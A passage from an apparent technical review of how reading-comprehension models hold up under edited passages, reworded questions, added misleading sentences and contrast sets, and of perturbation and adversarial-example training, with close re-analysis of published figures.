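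Since the typical edit to a SQuAD passage costs so little, a training method that made models immune to such edits would have almost nothing to add there. It could add more on questions that need calculation, or where an edit touches the sentence with the answer. (Wu and colleagues did retrain some of the smaller models on edited passages, which reduced the damage on the challenge sets.)

### Passages that have drifted from the training text

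Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in another 2025 paper, *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*. They asked whether a model reads a passage less well the more it differs from the version in the model's training data. This required models with public training data, so they used eight open ones with roughly 1 to 13 billion parameters, including several from the OLMo family.

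One study compared each edited passage with the Wikipedia text under the same article title in the model's training data and gave the pair a similarity score, where 1 means practically the same meaning. It then sorted the passages into ten bins by similarity and measured accuracy in each. On BoolQ, average accuracy fell by over 30% from the highest bin to the lowest. OLMo-2-7B scored 71.1% on passages with a similarity of 0.9 to 1.0 and 12.5% on those with a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2.

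A score of 12.5% on yes/no questions is well below the about 50% expected from guessing, mainly because the questions were filtered. Wu and colleagues first gave the model each question without the passage and discarded the ones it answered correctly, because those don't test whether it can read. For OLMo-2-7B, this removed 48.7% of the BoolQ items. The model gets all the remaining questions wrong without the passage, so it would score 0% if it ignored the passage and repeated its first answers. The accuracy figures therefore measure how often the passage corrects the model.

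A rough reconstruction puts the discarded questions back. Assume that the filter removed the same share from every bin, and that the model would still get those questions right with the passage in front of it. Its accuracy in the two bins would then be

0.487 + 0.513 × 0.711 ≈ 85%

0.487 + 0.513 × 0.125 ≈ 55%

That is still a large fall, but a model would score close to 55% if the passages in the lowest bin were useless to it, and there are reasons to suspect that some of them were. A yes/no answer doesn't appear in the passage as a phrase, so the researchers couldn't check that an edit had preserved it, as they did for SQuAD. For BoolQ they removed only passages shorter than 56 characters. A passage with a similarity below 0.2 to anything under its own article title has changed almost beyond recognition. The researchers prompted the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage didn't settle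 the question, but on BoolQ that reply always counts as wrong, even when it is sensible.

The scoring also adds some noise. A reply is marked correct if it contains the reference answer, so "yes" may fail to match "TRUE", and a reply that mentions both options may pass.

The bin may also have held very few questions. Wu and colleagues don't state the number in the text, but 12.5% is exactly one in eight, and most edits are small, so the bottom bins probably hold few questions. If the model got one question right out of eight, the 95% interval by the method they use runs from 2% to 47%.

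A test with human readers is the strongest evidence against blaming the passages. Annotators answered questions sampled equally from the bins in four of the datasets, and their accuracy did not fall consistently as similarity fell. The models' downward trend also appeared with other measures of similarity, with versions of the models not trained to follow instructions, and with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The effect is therefore probably real, but its cause is less certain, because a passage that differs greatly from the training text has usually also been heavily rewritten, and different bins contain different questions. Separating the effect of unfamiliar text from that of heavy rewriting would require heavy rewrites that some models had seen in training and others hadn't.

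The two papers' findings are easier to reconcile than their headline results suggest. On BoolQ, the typical edit lowered accuracy by about 4%, and the fall of over 30% is the difference between the edited passages most similar to the originals and those least similar. Most users who ask about a revised document have a version close to the original, but a company whose policies have been rewritten from scratch may see a larger drop in accuracy.

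### Newer models

The most capable model in these studies is a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the evidence doesn't cover the leading models of 2026. There appears to be no published test of those newer models on edited passages or on a new collection like that of Miller and colleagues. Work from 2026 on natural shift mostly covers other tasks or smaller models.

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used real requests that people had sent to OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. They trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on requests from one period, place or group of users and tested them on another. Their abstract reports large performance drops, with a "73% average loss". This figure is the share of side-by-side comparisons in which another language model preferred the answer of a rival trained on the period,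 place or group being tested, and both answers may have been correct. The result does suggest that training data resembling the users' own requests is valuable, which is relevant to any plan to spend a fixed budget on harder questions instead. They also cite the drift study for a decline of "up to 70%" in reading comprehension, without mentioning the filter.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, raise a doubt about scores that hardly fall. A model can be stable because it wasn't using the text properly to begin with. They studied a related task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and damaged the sentences, for example by deleting every noun or shuffling the words. Earlier models had kept much of their accuracy on such input, which no careful reader could do. Using eight large language models and 368 new items that none of the models could have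 seen, they concluded that this stability comes from shortcuts in the datasets and has little to do with memorised benchmarks.

Models might lose little accuracy on edited SQuAD passages because they ignore the passages, and this can be partly checked. In the drift study, four OLMo models answered only 2% to 6% of SQuAD 1.1 questions correctly without the passage, though the prompt invited them to abstain. Models of this kind evidently need the passage to answer SQuAD's questions, so ignoring it is unlikely to explain their small losses on the edited versions. The same four models answered between 36% and 61% of BoolQ questions correctly without the passage, so a steady score on edited BoolQ passages would be much weaker evidence that a model had used them.

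## Tests with reworded questions and misleading passages

Wikipedia's editors revise articles for their own reasons, so researchers can use their edits to measure how often a model fails, but seldom to find out why. They learn more about the cause by deliberately changing one thing in the passage or question without changing the trained model. They add misleading text to the passage, reword the question without changing its meaning, or make a small edit that changes the correct answer.

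### A misleading sentence at the end of the passage

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, gave the name AddSent to their program that ends each passage with a misleading sentence. One of their examples starts from the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" The procedure has four steps:

1. The program swaps key words so that the sentence will be about something else. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
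2. It takes a fake answer from a fixed list, matching the type of the right answer as well as it can. Here it picks "Central Park".
3. It turns the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowdworkers correct the grammar, and other crowdworkers discard sentences that are still ungrammatical or that contradict the right answer.

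Each question has at most five approved sentences. AddSent tries them all on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A milder version, AddOneSent, picks one at random.

On 1,000 SQuAD questions, the average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4 with AddSent and to 46.6 with AddOneSent. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 with AddSent and to 89.2 with AddOneSent. AddSent exaggerates the human loss because it counts the worst result out of up to five attempts, and people make occasional mistakes anyway. AddOneSent gives the fairer comparison, with models losing about 29 points and people losing 3.4.

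The added sentence clearly caused the errors. When the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely switched from a right answer to a wrong one, they took the wrong answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the failures and found only one in which the added sentence could pass as an answer to the question.

Word matching explains much of this. BiDAF did better when the passage repeated part of the question exactly, since the true sentence could then compete with the fake one. For the version that combines several copies of the model, 41.5% of the questions it still got right shared four consecutive words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong.

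Another version of the test, AddAny, appends ten words of gibberish that a search program has tuned against a particular model. It cut the average F1 of four models to 6.7, but the gibberish worked much less well on models it wasn't tuned against. BiDAF scored 4.8 on gibberish tuned against it and 57.1 on gibberish tuned against another model, Match-LSTM. With AddSent, the corresponding scores were 34.3 and 40.3. AddSent therefore exposes a weakness that the models share and that adversarial training would need to fix.

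### Misleading text and later models

Models with large-scale pretraining, such as BERT, do better. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, a BERT model with perturbation training scored highest on AddSent and AddOneSent, mostly because it also did well on ordinary questions. A modified BERT in *Improving Lexical Embeddings for Robust Question Answering* (2022) scored about 4 points higher than the standard model on each test.

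*Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared four models on altered versions of RACE, the multiple-choice exam benchmark. Its version of AddSent makes sentences from the wrong options and inserts two of these at random places in the passage. Another alteration swaps neighbouring letters in key words to imitate typing errors. A third replaces the wrong options with phrases from the passage. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

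| | Original | Misleading sentences | Misspelt key words | Wrong options from the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 68.5 | 25.5 | 48.8 | 32.9 |
| XLNet | 79.9 | 54.1 | 63.4 | 44.0 |
| RoBERTa | 83.7 | 62.3 | 69.4 | 48.8 |
| ALBERT | 86.0 | 69.2 | 73.0 | 52.0 |
| People (samples of 50) | 100 | 89.8 | 94.0 | 95.9 |

The misleading sentences reduced BERT's accuracy to the level of guessing among four options. ALBERT, the best model on the original questions, lost 17 points, and human annotators lost about 10. Si and colleagues attribute the human mistakes to ordinary misreading, but the annotators made no mistakes on the original questions, so the added sentences may have confused them too. Nobody corrected the grammar of the added sentences, and some are odd. One, in a story about a skateboard park, reads "Larkin was trying to dissuade Mr. Lyons to beautify the neighbourhood."

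The new wrong options are stronger evidence of a weakness in the models. All four models lost between 34 and 36 points, though the passage and the question stayed the same and people got nearly everything right. A model that matches words is more likely to choose a wrong option that quotes the passage. The better models had lost fewer points than BERT to misleading sentences, but they lost about as many as BERT to the new options.

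### Reworded questions

In *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, Gan and Ng (2019) made two sets of reworded SQuAD questions. Results on the two sets differ so much that a single figure for "paraphrase robustness" would be meaningless.

The larger set has 1,062 mild rewordings. A program rewrote each question using near-synonyms, for example turning "What was happening to subscriber numbers" into "What was going on with subscriber numbers". A rewording went into the set only if two annotators agreed that it kept the meaning.

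For the smaller set, Gan and Ng wrote 56 questions by hand, using words that appear near a wrong answer in the passage. According to one passage, *Doctor Who* instalments "have been televised since 1963" and the series moved to high definition with a 2009 special. A model correctly answered "2009" to "In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV?" When the question became "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?", it answered "1963".

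| Model | F1 before and after mild rewording | F1 before and after borrowing words |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.8 → 87.6 | 89.3 → 63.2 |
| DrQA | 76.3 → 74.3 | 81.0 → 48.9 |
| BiDAF | 76.9 → 73.5 | 81.6 → 38.3 |

BERT's exact matches fell by 40 out of 1,062 questions after mild rewording, and by 14 out of 56 when the rewording borrowed words from near a wrong answer in the passage. The second set is small, and Gan and Ng could write such questions only where the passage contained a wrong answer of the right type with usable words around it. Their paper describes no independent check that these 56 questions kept their meaning. Still, the falls are much too large for a few faulty questions to explain.

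Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for simple rewrite rules that keep the meaning of a question but make a model answer wrongly. Their program paraphrased questions by translating them into French or Portuguese and back, identified the paraphrases that changed the model's answer, and generalised the changes in wording into rules. It dropped rules that altered the meaning too often.

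Each of the rewording rules shown for a version of BiDAF caused the model to get wrong between 1% and 3% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Shortening "What is" to "What's" made 70 correct answers wrong, and adding a second question mark made 202 wrong. The model answered "1,230 km" to "How long is the Rhine?", but "more than 1,050,000" when the question ended with two question marks.

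A contraction probably does less harm, in the usual case, than these percentages suggest. The program chose rules that caused many mistakes, and it didn't count the wrong answers that a rule corrected. Some of the mistakes are also minor, such as shortening the answer from "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct" to "teacher misconduct".

### Small edits that change the answer

All the tests so far keep the correct answer the same. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), researchers who knew a dataset well, in most cases its creators, made small edits to test examples, usually in ways that changed the correct answer. The edited versions of an example are called its contrast set.

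One passage describes a man called Tom as "a dissolute alcoholic", and the model has to judge whether he is likely to drink every other night. The edited passage describes him as someone "who keeps very healthy habits". In DROP, the benchmark that requires counting and arithmetic, researchers reversed the order of two events by swapping their dates. They edited without looking at a model's answers, to avoid targeting the quirks of one system.

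| Dataset | Model | Original score | Score on edited versions | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | MTMSN | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | XLNet | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | RoBERTa | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | RoBERTa | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Consistency is the share of examples for which the model answers the original and every edited version correctly. It can reveal a failure that average accuracy does not show. Suppose the correct answers to an original question and its edited version are "yes" and "no", but a model ignores the edit and answers "yes" to both. Its accuracy is 50%, which could be mistaken for partial understanding, but its consistency is zero.

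Some of the edited versions were also harder for people. On Quoref, which tests whether a reader can tell whom a pronoun refers to, human F1 fell from 95.2 to 88.4, so the added difficulty could account for almost half of XLNet's 15-point loss. On ROPES, people lost 3 points and RoBERTa lost 15. Gardner and colleagues give no human score for DROP, where some edits added a step of reasoning. The extra steps can't be the main explanation for MTMSN's losses on DROP, because its F1 was 67.5 on questions with an added step and only 47.3 on questions where the order of events had changed.

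### Too sensitive to wording, or not sensitive enough to meaning

Jia and Liang call a model oversensitive if its answer changes when the meaning hasn't, and overstable if its answer doesn't change when the meaning does in a way that matters. The *Doctor Who* model was oversensitive because it gave different answers to two versions of one question. A model that answers a question about ABC with a fact about NBC is overstable.

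Word matching can produce both faults, even though they sound like opposites. A model that relies on it will answer from a different sentence when rewording the question changes the word overlap, and it will answer from any false sentence that contains enough of the question's words.

A model that ignored the question would get a perfect stability score on a test that only reworded questions. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) found something close to this in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. Among the smaller language models they tested, the less accurate ones tended to change their answers less often when questions were reworded. The six weakest had almost identical scores on each benchmark, between 22% and 27% on questions with four options, which is how models would score if they always picked the same option number.

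Contrast sets alone have the reverse problem. On yes/no questions, a model that changed its answer after every edit would appear to understand the text, even if it couldn't tell which edits should change the answer. Passing both kinds of test is better evidence of reading, but it isn't proof because, as Gardner and colleagues point out, such tests can show that a model has failed to learn something, but no finite set of edits can show that it has learned it.

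### Large language models and reworded questions

Lunardi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five rewordings of almost every question in six multiple-choice benchmarks, then tested 34 language models on all the versions. One benchmark was MMLU, which has exam-style questions on 57 subjects. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored lower on reworded questions than on the originals, five scored about the same and one scored higher.

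MMLU questions have no passage, so this result concerns rewording rather than reading. The study also includes RACE, whose questions depend on a passage, but the prompt printed in the paper has slots only for the question and the options. The best of the 34 models scored 74% on RACE, well below ALBERT's 86% in 2020, so the models may have answered without the passage.

The count of 28 shows that losses are common, but it doesn't measure their size. Lunardi and colleagues drew 1,000 random mixtures of wordings and checked whether a model's original score fell within the middle half of the resulting scores. Each mixture had about 14,000 questions, so wordings that help a model and wordings that hurt it nearly cancel out. If wording decided the outcome on a fifth of the questions, the middle half would be only about a quarter of a percentage point wide, so a model could count among the 28 after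 losing a fraction of a point.

The paper reports an average accuracy of 54% on reworded questions across all models. The average on the original questions is about 58.5% if each benchmark counts equally, but just under 55% if each question does. The paper doesn't specify which method produced the 54%, so the average drop in accuracy could be more than four points or less than one.

Individual answers were less stable than the averages. On average, models gave more than one answer across the six wordings for 15% to 30% of questions. Changes from wrong to right can offset changes from right to wrong, so much of this instability doesn't show up in the overall score.

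Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, measured this instability directly. Two commercial models reworded questions from MMLU and three other benchmarks, and Choi then compared each tested model's accuracy on the three versions of every question. The score is

XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation of accuracy across the three versions)

so each additional point means half as much variation. On general-knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.19 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.43, which correspond to average standard deviations of 0.22 and 0.09. On mathematical questions Claude reached 5.16, or 0.03.

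These figures overstate how unstable models are on ordinary questions. Choi kept a question only if Llama-3.1-8B answered just one or two of its three versions correctly for every order of the options, which removed about two thirds of the candidates. This selection also guarantees that Llama-3.1-8B looks bad next to the other models, including larger ones in its own family. Consistency again differs from accuracy. Mistral-7B was more consistent than Llama-3.1-8B on the mathematical questions but got only 34% of them right, compared with 74% for Llama-3.1-8B. Choi deliberately left out questions with passages, so RoParQ doesn't test reading comprehension either.

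The models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the results may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

### Changed meanings and memorised questions

A model can score lower on reworded questions because the rewording changed the question's meaning. The risk is greatest when a program writes the new version and nobody checks it. In Gan and Ng's study, annotators rated the machine-written paraphrases as keeping the original meaning only 78.1% of the time, before the filtering that produced the final test set. Today's language models presumably paraphrase better than a 2019 program, but they still make mistakes. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found cases where the rewriting model had added or omitted information despite automatic checks.

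A modest number of such errors could explain a good part of the reported losses. In Navarro Carranza's test, two models with 7 billion parameters lost between 6 and 10 points on reworded school science questions. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 90% to 84% on the easier set. Suppose that a share *d* of the rewordings had become unanswerable and that the model guessed among four options on those, while the others made no difference. The loss would be

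*d* × (0.90 − 0.25) = 0.06, so *d* ≈ 9%

Nobody has shown that 9% of the rewordings were faulty, but the study gives no error rate that would rule it out.

Lunardi and colleagues found that the models gave a growing number of different answers as more rewordings were added. They take this as indirect evidence that the rewordings vary the language while preserving the meaning. But the number of different answers can never fall as questions are added, so faulty rewordings would produce the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge that the rewordings need checking by hand. For now, the most trustworthy estimate of the effect of rewording alone is the loss of 2 to 3 points on Gan and Ng's mild rewordings, where two people approved every question, though it covers only three older models.

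Memorisation is another possible cause. A language model may answer a benchmark question correctly because it memorised the question in training, then get a reworded version wrong. In that case, the lower score better predicts how the model would do on new questions. Lunardi and colleagues conjecture that this happened with older benchmarks, where more models tended to lose accuracy. The correlation is weak (−0.33), is based on six benchmarks and isn't statistically significant. Navarro Carranza didn't check for memorisation.

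Earlier exposure to the test questions can't explain why BiDAF and DrQA lost accuracy in Gan and Ng's tests. Those models learned the task from SQuAD's training questions, and the reworded questions came from the separate development set. A clean test of large language models would use new questions that no model could have seen, each written in two ways. If people checked that both wordings meant the same thing, any gap in accuracy would be due to the wording.

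### Effects on model rankings

Mild rewording of questions hardly changes how models rank. Lunardi and colleagues compared the rankings on original and reworded questions using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. It was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so fewer than 5% of pairs swapped. The models' accuracy ranged from near chance to almost 90%, and differences that large are hard to reverse.

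Misleading sentences change the models' ranking much more. Among Jia and Liang's sixteen models, 40 of the 120 pairs swapped places between the original questions and AddSent. On the original questions, DCR was second from last at 69.3, while the best version of BiDAF scored 80.0. On AddSent, DCR beat that version of BiDAF by 37.8 to 34.2. Many of the sixteen had similar original scores, so some of the swaps are probably due to chance. Even so, someone choosing a model for documents full of text that resembles the answer but is wrong couldn't rely on the ordinary leaderboard.

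### How often users meet such inputs

None of these tests measures how common its inputs are, because researchers or programs created every altered example. Gan and Ng argue that sentences like Jia and Liang's are unnatural and unlikely to appear in real passages, whereas people reword questions all the time. Those sentences are artificial, but text about a similar company or a different year is common. An ordinary Wikipedia edit caused the Goldman Sachs error, and a search component that returns several related documents can easily put text that nearly answers the question next to the answer.

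Questions that borrow words from near a wrong answer are probably less common in real use than in Gan and Ng's small set, because most users haven't read the passage and can match its wording only by chance. Typing errors are common, but Si and colleagues misspelt many of the words that mattered most for each question, which a careless typist would do only occasionally.

Users ask the same question in different words, so a model's accuracy in use is an average over those wordings. If a model scores lower on mildly reworded questions than on a benchmark's original ones, the drop measures how far the benchmark overstates that average, provided that the rewordings resemble what people type. Rewordings made by a program that substitutes near-synonyms may not resemble real questions. Search logs in which many people ask for the same thing in different words are a better source.

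## Training experiments with perturbed and generated examples

When a model fails a stress test, an obvious remedy is to train it on inputs like those in the test. Researchers have tried two ways of doing this that don't require people to write new questions. Perturbation training changes the numbers that represent the words, and it usually brings a small gain on most tests. Training on generated adversarial examples changes the words themselves. It can bring a very large gain on the test the examples imitate, but some of that gain comes from the model learning new shortcuts.

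### How perturbation training works

A model first turns each word into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Ordinary training then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. In their 2019 experiments, Yang and colleagues added a second pass for each batch of questions:

1. Compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the word vectors x (the direction of its steepest rise).
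2. Form the perturbation r = εg/‖g‖, a step of length ε in that direction.
3. Run the model on x + r, keeping the same correct answer.
4. Adjust the parameters to reduce the sum of the two losses, L(x) + L(x + r).

Suppose a word vector had only two numbers, x = (0.20, 0.50), and the gradient of the loss were g = (3, 4). The length of g is 5, so with ε = 0.01 the step is r = (0.006, 0.008), and the model also trains on (0.206, 0.508). If the loss is roughly linear over such a short distance, it rises by about g · r = 0.05, and no other step of that length raises it more. For SQuAD, Yang and colleagues made the step 1% as long as the word vectors, and for RACE they made it 0.1% as long.

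A second version, virtual adversarial training, doesn't need the correct answers. It looks for the small step that most changes the model's predicted probabilities, and trains the model to keep its predictions before and after the step alike. To find that step, it computes the gradient of the difference between the two predictions, starting from a tiny random step. It can't start from no step at all, because the two predictions would then be identical, so the difference would be at its minimum and its gradient would be zero, giving no direction to follow.

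Both versions train a model to give the same answer when its word vectors change slightly. This is only a weak reason to expect the model to resist a misleading sentence, which adds a dozen or so new words to the passage.

### Ordinary questions and misleading sentences

Perturbation training raised the F1 of a large BERT model on SQuAD 1.1 from 91.4 to 92.2, and its accuracy on RACE from 70.5% to 72.4%. The virtual version of this training also reached 92.2 on SQuAD. When Yang and colleagues combined the two methods and added SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions as unlabelled data, the score rose to 92.4. The newer XLNet and RoBERTa models scored about 94.5 on the same questions without perturbation training.

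The model that scored 92.4 on SQuAD scored 63.5 on AddSent, the test that ends each passage with a misleading sentence, compared with 61.0 for the ordinary BERT. A gain of 2.5 points looks better than the 1.0 on ordinary questions, but AddSent left far more room for improvement. BERT fell 39 points short of a perfect score there, and the training recovered 2.5/39.0 = 6.4% of the shortfall. On ordinary questions it recovered 1.0/8.6 = 11.6%. (The paper prints 13.2%, apparently because it divides by the shortfall after training.)

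Two later experiments had more favourable results. In *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021), Yang, Cui and colleagues used RoBERTa, took two gradient steps for each perturbation instead of one, and averaged four runs. They also tried a variant that gives every occurrence of a word in the passage the same shift, with a separate shift for the word in the question. This variant scored an F1 of 64.7 on AddSent, slightly higher than the standard method's 63.2.

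Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, moved the perturbation to pretraining, in which BERT learns to predict hidden words in Wikipedia text. They used the virtual version because several words may fit a gap, so the hidden word is not the only reasonable answer. Their method, ALUM, minimises

L(f(x), y) + α × max L(f(x + δ), f(x))

where f(x) is the model's prediction, y is the hidden word and δ is the perturbation. The weight α was 10, so keeping predictions stable counted heavily. ALUM ran for the second half of a million training steps, and the models then learned SQuAD in the ordinary way.

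An ALUM step takes about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary one, so Liu and colleagues also trained an ordinary BERT for 1.6 million steps to match the total training time. The extra steps alone raised AddSent F1 from 54.0 to 56.2. ALUM reached 60.4, so about a third of its advantage over the standard BERT could come from longer training.

The table shows F1 before and after perturbation training, and the figure in brackets is the share of the shortfall that the training recovered. The row for Liu and colleagues starts from the BERT model with matched training time, and the row for 2021 gives results for the standard method.

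| Experiment | SQuAD 1.1 | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2019 | 91.4 → 92.4 (11.6%) | 61.0 → 63.5 (6.4%) | 71.1 → 72.5 (4.8%) |
| Liu and colleagues, 2020 | 89.6 → 90.8 (11.5%) | 56.2 → 60.4 (9.6%) | 65.7 → 69.8 (12.0%) |
| Yang and colleagues, 2021 | 91.5 → 92.1 (7.1%) | 59.7 → 63.2 (8.7%) | 68.8 → 72.6 (12.2%) |

Liu and colleagues describe their result as an improvement in both general performance and robustness, whereas the 2019 paper says that perturbation training helps little against misleading sentences. The two disagree less than their wording suggests. Both found higher scores on every test, but the 2019 paper counts only gains beyond the general improvement as robustness. By that standard, ALUM is not clearly more resistant to misleading sentences, and the 2021 results show a little extra resistance. In all three experiments, the trained model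 still scored 36 to 40 points below a perfect score on AddSent.

The methods also differ in when they perturb the model. ALUM does so during pretraining on 13 gigabytes of text, while Yang and colleagues did so later, during fine-tuning on about 88,000 questions. Awadalla and colleagues found that perturbation during fine-tuning had no noticeable benefit on new text, but this result may not apply to ALUM because it perturbs the model at the earlier stage.

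### Rare words

Perturbation training helped most where the text contained many rare words. Yang and colleagues sorted SQuAD 2.0's development questions by the share of words in the question and passage that were among the 10,000 least frequent in the training set. Where rare words made up less than 1% of the text, perturbation training raised F1 by 0.9, from 85.4 to 86.3. Where they made up more than 5%, it raised F1 by 2.2, from 82.4 to 84.6. All F1 figures are averages over three models.

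Yang and colleagues suggest that a model sees rare words too seldom to learn good vectors for them, and that perturbation helps to refine these vectors. They didn't examine the vectors, so this is a conjecture. Such an effect would matter in practice, since legal and medical documents contain many words that are rare elsewhere. Liu and colleagues provide some indirect support. On three biomedical datasets in which a model finds names of things such as genes and diseases, ALUM scored between 0.8 and 2.3 points higher than a standard BERT. But that BERT was the one with less training time, and finding names is an easier task than answering questions.

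### Training on misleading sentences

Generated adversarial examples can raise AddSent scores far more than perturbation does. In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) added passages containing AddSent's misleading sentences to the training data for a strong model of the time, so that these passages made up 20% of the data. F1 on AddSent rose from 42 to 80. They then moved the misleading sentence to other places in the test passages.

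| Training data | Ordinary questions | Sentence at the end (AddSent) | Sentence at the start | Random position | At the start, with new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent examples | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With varied examples | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

The model in the second row had mostly learned to ignore the last sentence, because answers there were almost always wrong in the added examples. It could also memorise AddSent's fixed list of fake answers. Jia and Liang had noticed the same weakness when they retrained BiDAF.

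Wang and Bansal's varied examples put the misleading sentence in a random place and draw the fake answer from all SQuAD answers of the right type. The model in the third row scored about the same wherever the sentence was, but lost about one point on ordinary questions. Wang and Bansal recovered most of that loss by marking whether each word in the passage had a synonym or antonym in the question, and vice versa. With these markers, the model scored 84.5 on ordinary questions and 78.9 on AddSent. Without adversarial examples, the same markers hardly helped, and AddSent F1 was only 44.6. Ordinary SQuAD evidently contains too few misleading sentences for a model to learn how to use the antonym markers.

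This is the best result for training on generated examples, because the gain persists under changes that would make a crude shortcut fail. But every test used the same method, rewording a question and swapping some names or key words, and antonym markers suit that method particularly well. A misleading paragraph about a rival company's similar product would follow a less regular pattern.

### Scores that are too good

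Si and colleagues used RACE to look for signs that a model had learned a new shortcut. They altered a random quarter of the training questions, added the altered versions to the original training set and trained RoBERTa on the combined set. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. The last column is for a model trained on all four kinds of alteration together. In the fourth kind, a program writes new wrong options.

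| Test | No added examples | Misleading sentences | Misspelt key words | Wrong options from the passage | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.7 | 82.1 | 81.5 | 80.0 | 81.0 |
| Misleading sentences | 62.3 | 88.0 | 57.8 | 76.2 | 88.0 |
| Misspelt key words | 69.4 | 67.5 | 74.1 | 66.4 | 75.4 |
| Wrong options from the passage | 48.8 | 47.0 | 44.9 | 89.4 | 89.9 |

After training on misleading sentences, RoBERTa scored higher on passages that contained them (88.0%) than on the original passages (82.1%). A misleading sentence shouldn't make a question easier, unless the model can recognise it and rule out the option it contains.

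Si and colleagues inserted a sentence made from the question and the correct answer into the passage. The ordinary RoBERTa got 95.8% of these questions right, since the added sentence practically gave the answer away. The model trained on misleading sentences got 19.7% right, and the one trained on all four kinds got 11.3%, both below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. These two models had learned to reject any option that appeared in a sentence resembling the question. This shortcut could do harm in use, because real documents often restate a point in words close to a reader's question, as in a summary or a list of frequently asked questions.

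The new wrong options had a different flaw, because a model can score well on these tests largely by recognising their style. When Si and colleagues trained and tested RoBERTa on the options alone, it chose correctly 39.8% of the time with the original options, 73.8% when the wrong ones came from the passage and 83.7% when a program had written them.

Training with wrong options copied from the passage also raised the score on misleading sentences, from 62.3% to 76.2%. Si and colleagues suggest that the model came to rely less on matching text, but it may instead have learned from this data that an option quoted in the passage is probably wrong. A model following that rule would also reject the two wrong options that the misleading sentences quote.

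The gain on misspelt words, from 69.4% to 74.1%, is smaller but easier to believe. The misspellings don't reveal which option is right, and the model still did worse on misspelt text than on clean text.

### Mixtures of generated examples

If one kind of generated example teaches a shortcut, a mixture of several might prevent it. Maharana and Bansal (2020), in *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension*, combined six kinds:

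- one misleading sentence at a random place in the passage
- two or more such sentences
- a sentence that contains the right answer but doesn't support it
- a misleading sentence in place of the one with the answer, which makes the question unanswerable
- a reworded question
- synonyms in the sentence that contains the answer

Researchers added one altered copy of every SQuAD 2.0 training question, choosing at random among six kinds of alteration, and trained RoBERTa further on the doubled set. Its F1 score rose on all six kinds of altered question but fell from 81.2 to 78.8 on unaltered ones.

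This experiment also shows signs of shortcuts. The trained model scored 68.0 with one misleading sentence in the passage and 79.4 with two, slightly higher than its score with none. A careful reader is unlikely to find two misleading sentences easier than one, so the model may have learned to recognize the pair.

In a separate test, such training helped most on examples similar to those it used. Maharana and Bansal trained a model on single misleading sentences only. Its F1 rose from 45.3 to 76.5 on passages with two misleading sentences, but by only 5.3 points when synonyms replaced words in the answer sentence and by 1.6 points on reworded questions. It fell by 6.8 points when the answer was missing from the passage.

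Their results on text from new sources are more encouraging. They tested the SQuAD-trained models on NewsQA's news articles and on TriviaQA, which pairs trivia questions with web pages. They also used a program to search for a better mixture of training examples. In each of 100 rounds, the program chose how often to use each kind of example, trained a model and measured its F1 on development questions from the target dataset. It used these scores to choose the next mixture.

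| Training data | NewsQA test F1 | TriviaQA test F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 only | 45.0 | 36.0 |
| With an equal mixture | 46.3 | 37.8 |
| With a searched mixture | 49.0 | 41.0 |

The equal mixture lowered the score on SQuAD and raised it on both new sources, as the argument for hard questions predicts. The gains were small, and on the development questions the scores changed by only −0.1 for NewsQA and +0.4 for TriviaQA. Maharana and Bansal did not compare the mixture with an equal number of additional ordinary questions, so some of the benefit may come from the extra training data.

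The searched mixture did better on both datasets, but the search needed labelled questions from the target dataset. Maharana and Bansal describe this as generalising without training data from the target, which is true only in that the model never trained directly on those questions. The search also produced very different mixtures for the two datasets, applying question rewording with a probability of 0.83 for TriviaQA and never for NewsQA. Which hard examples help therefore depends on where people will use the model.

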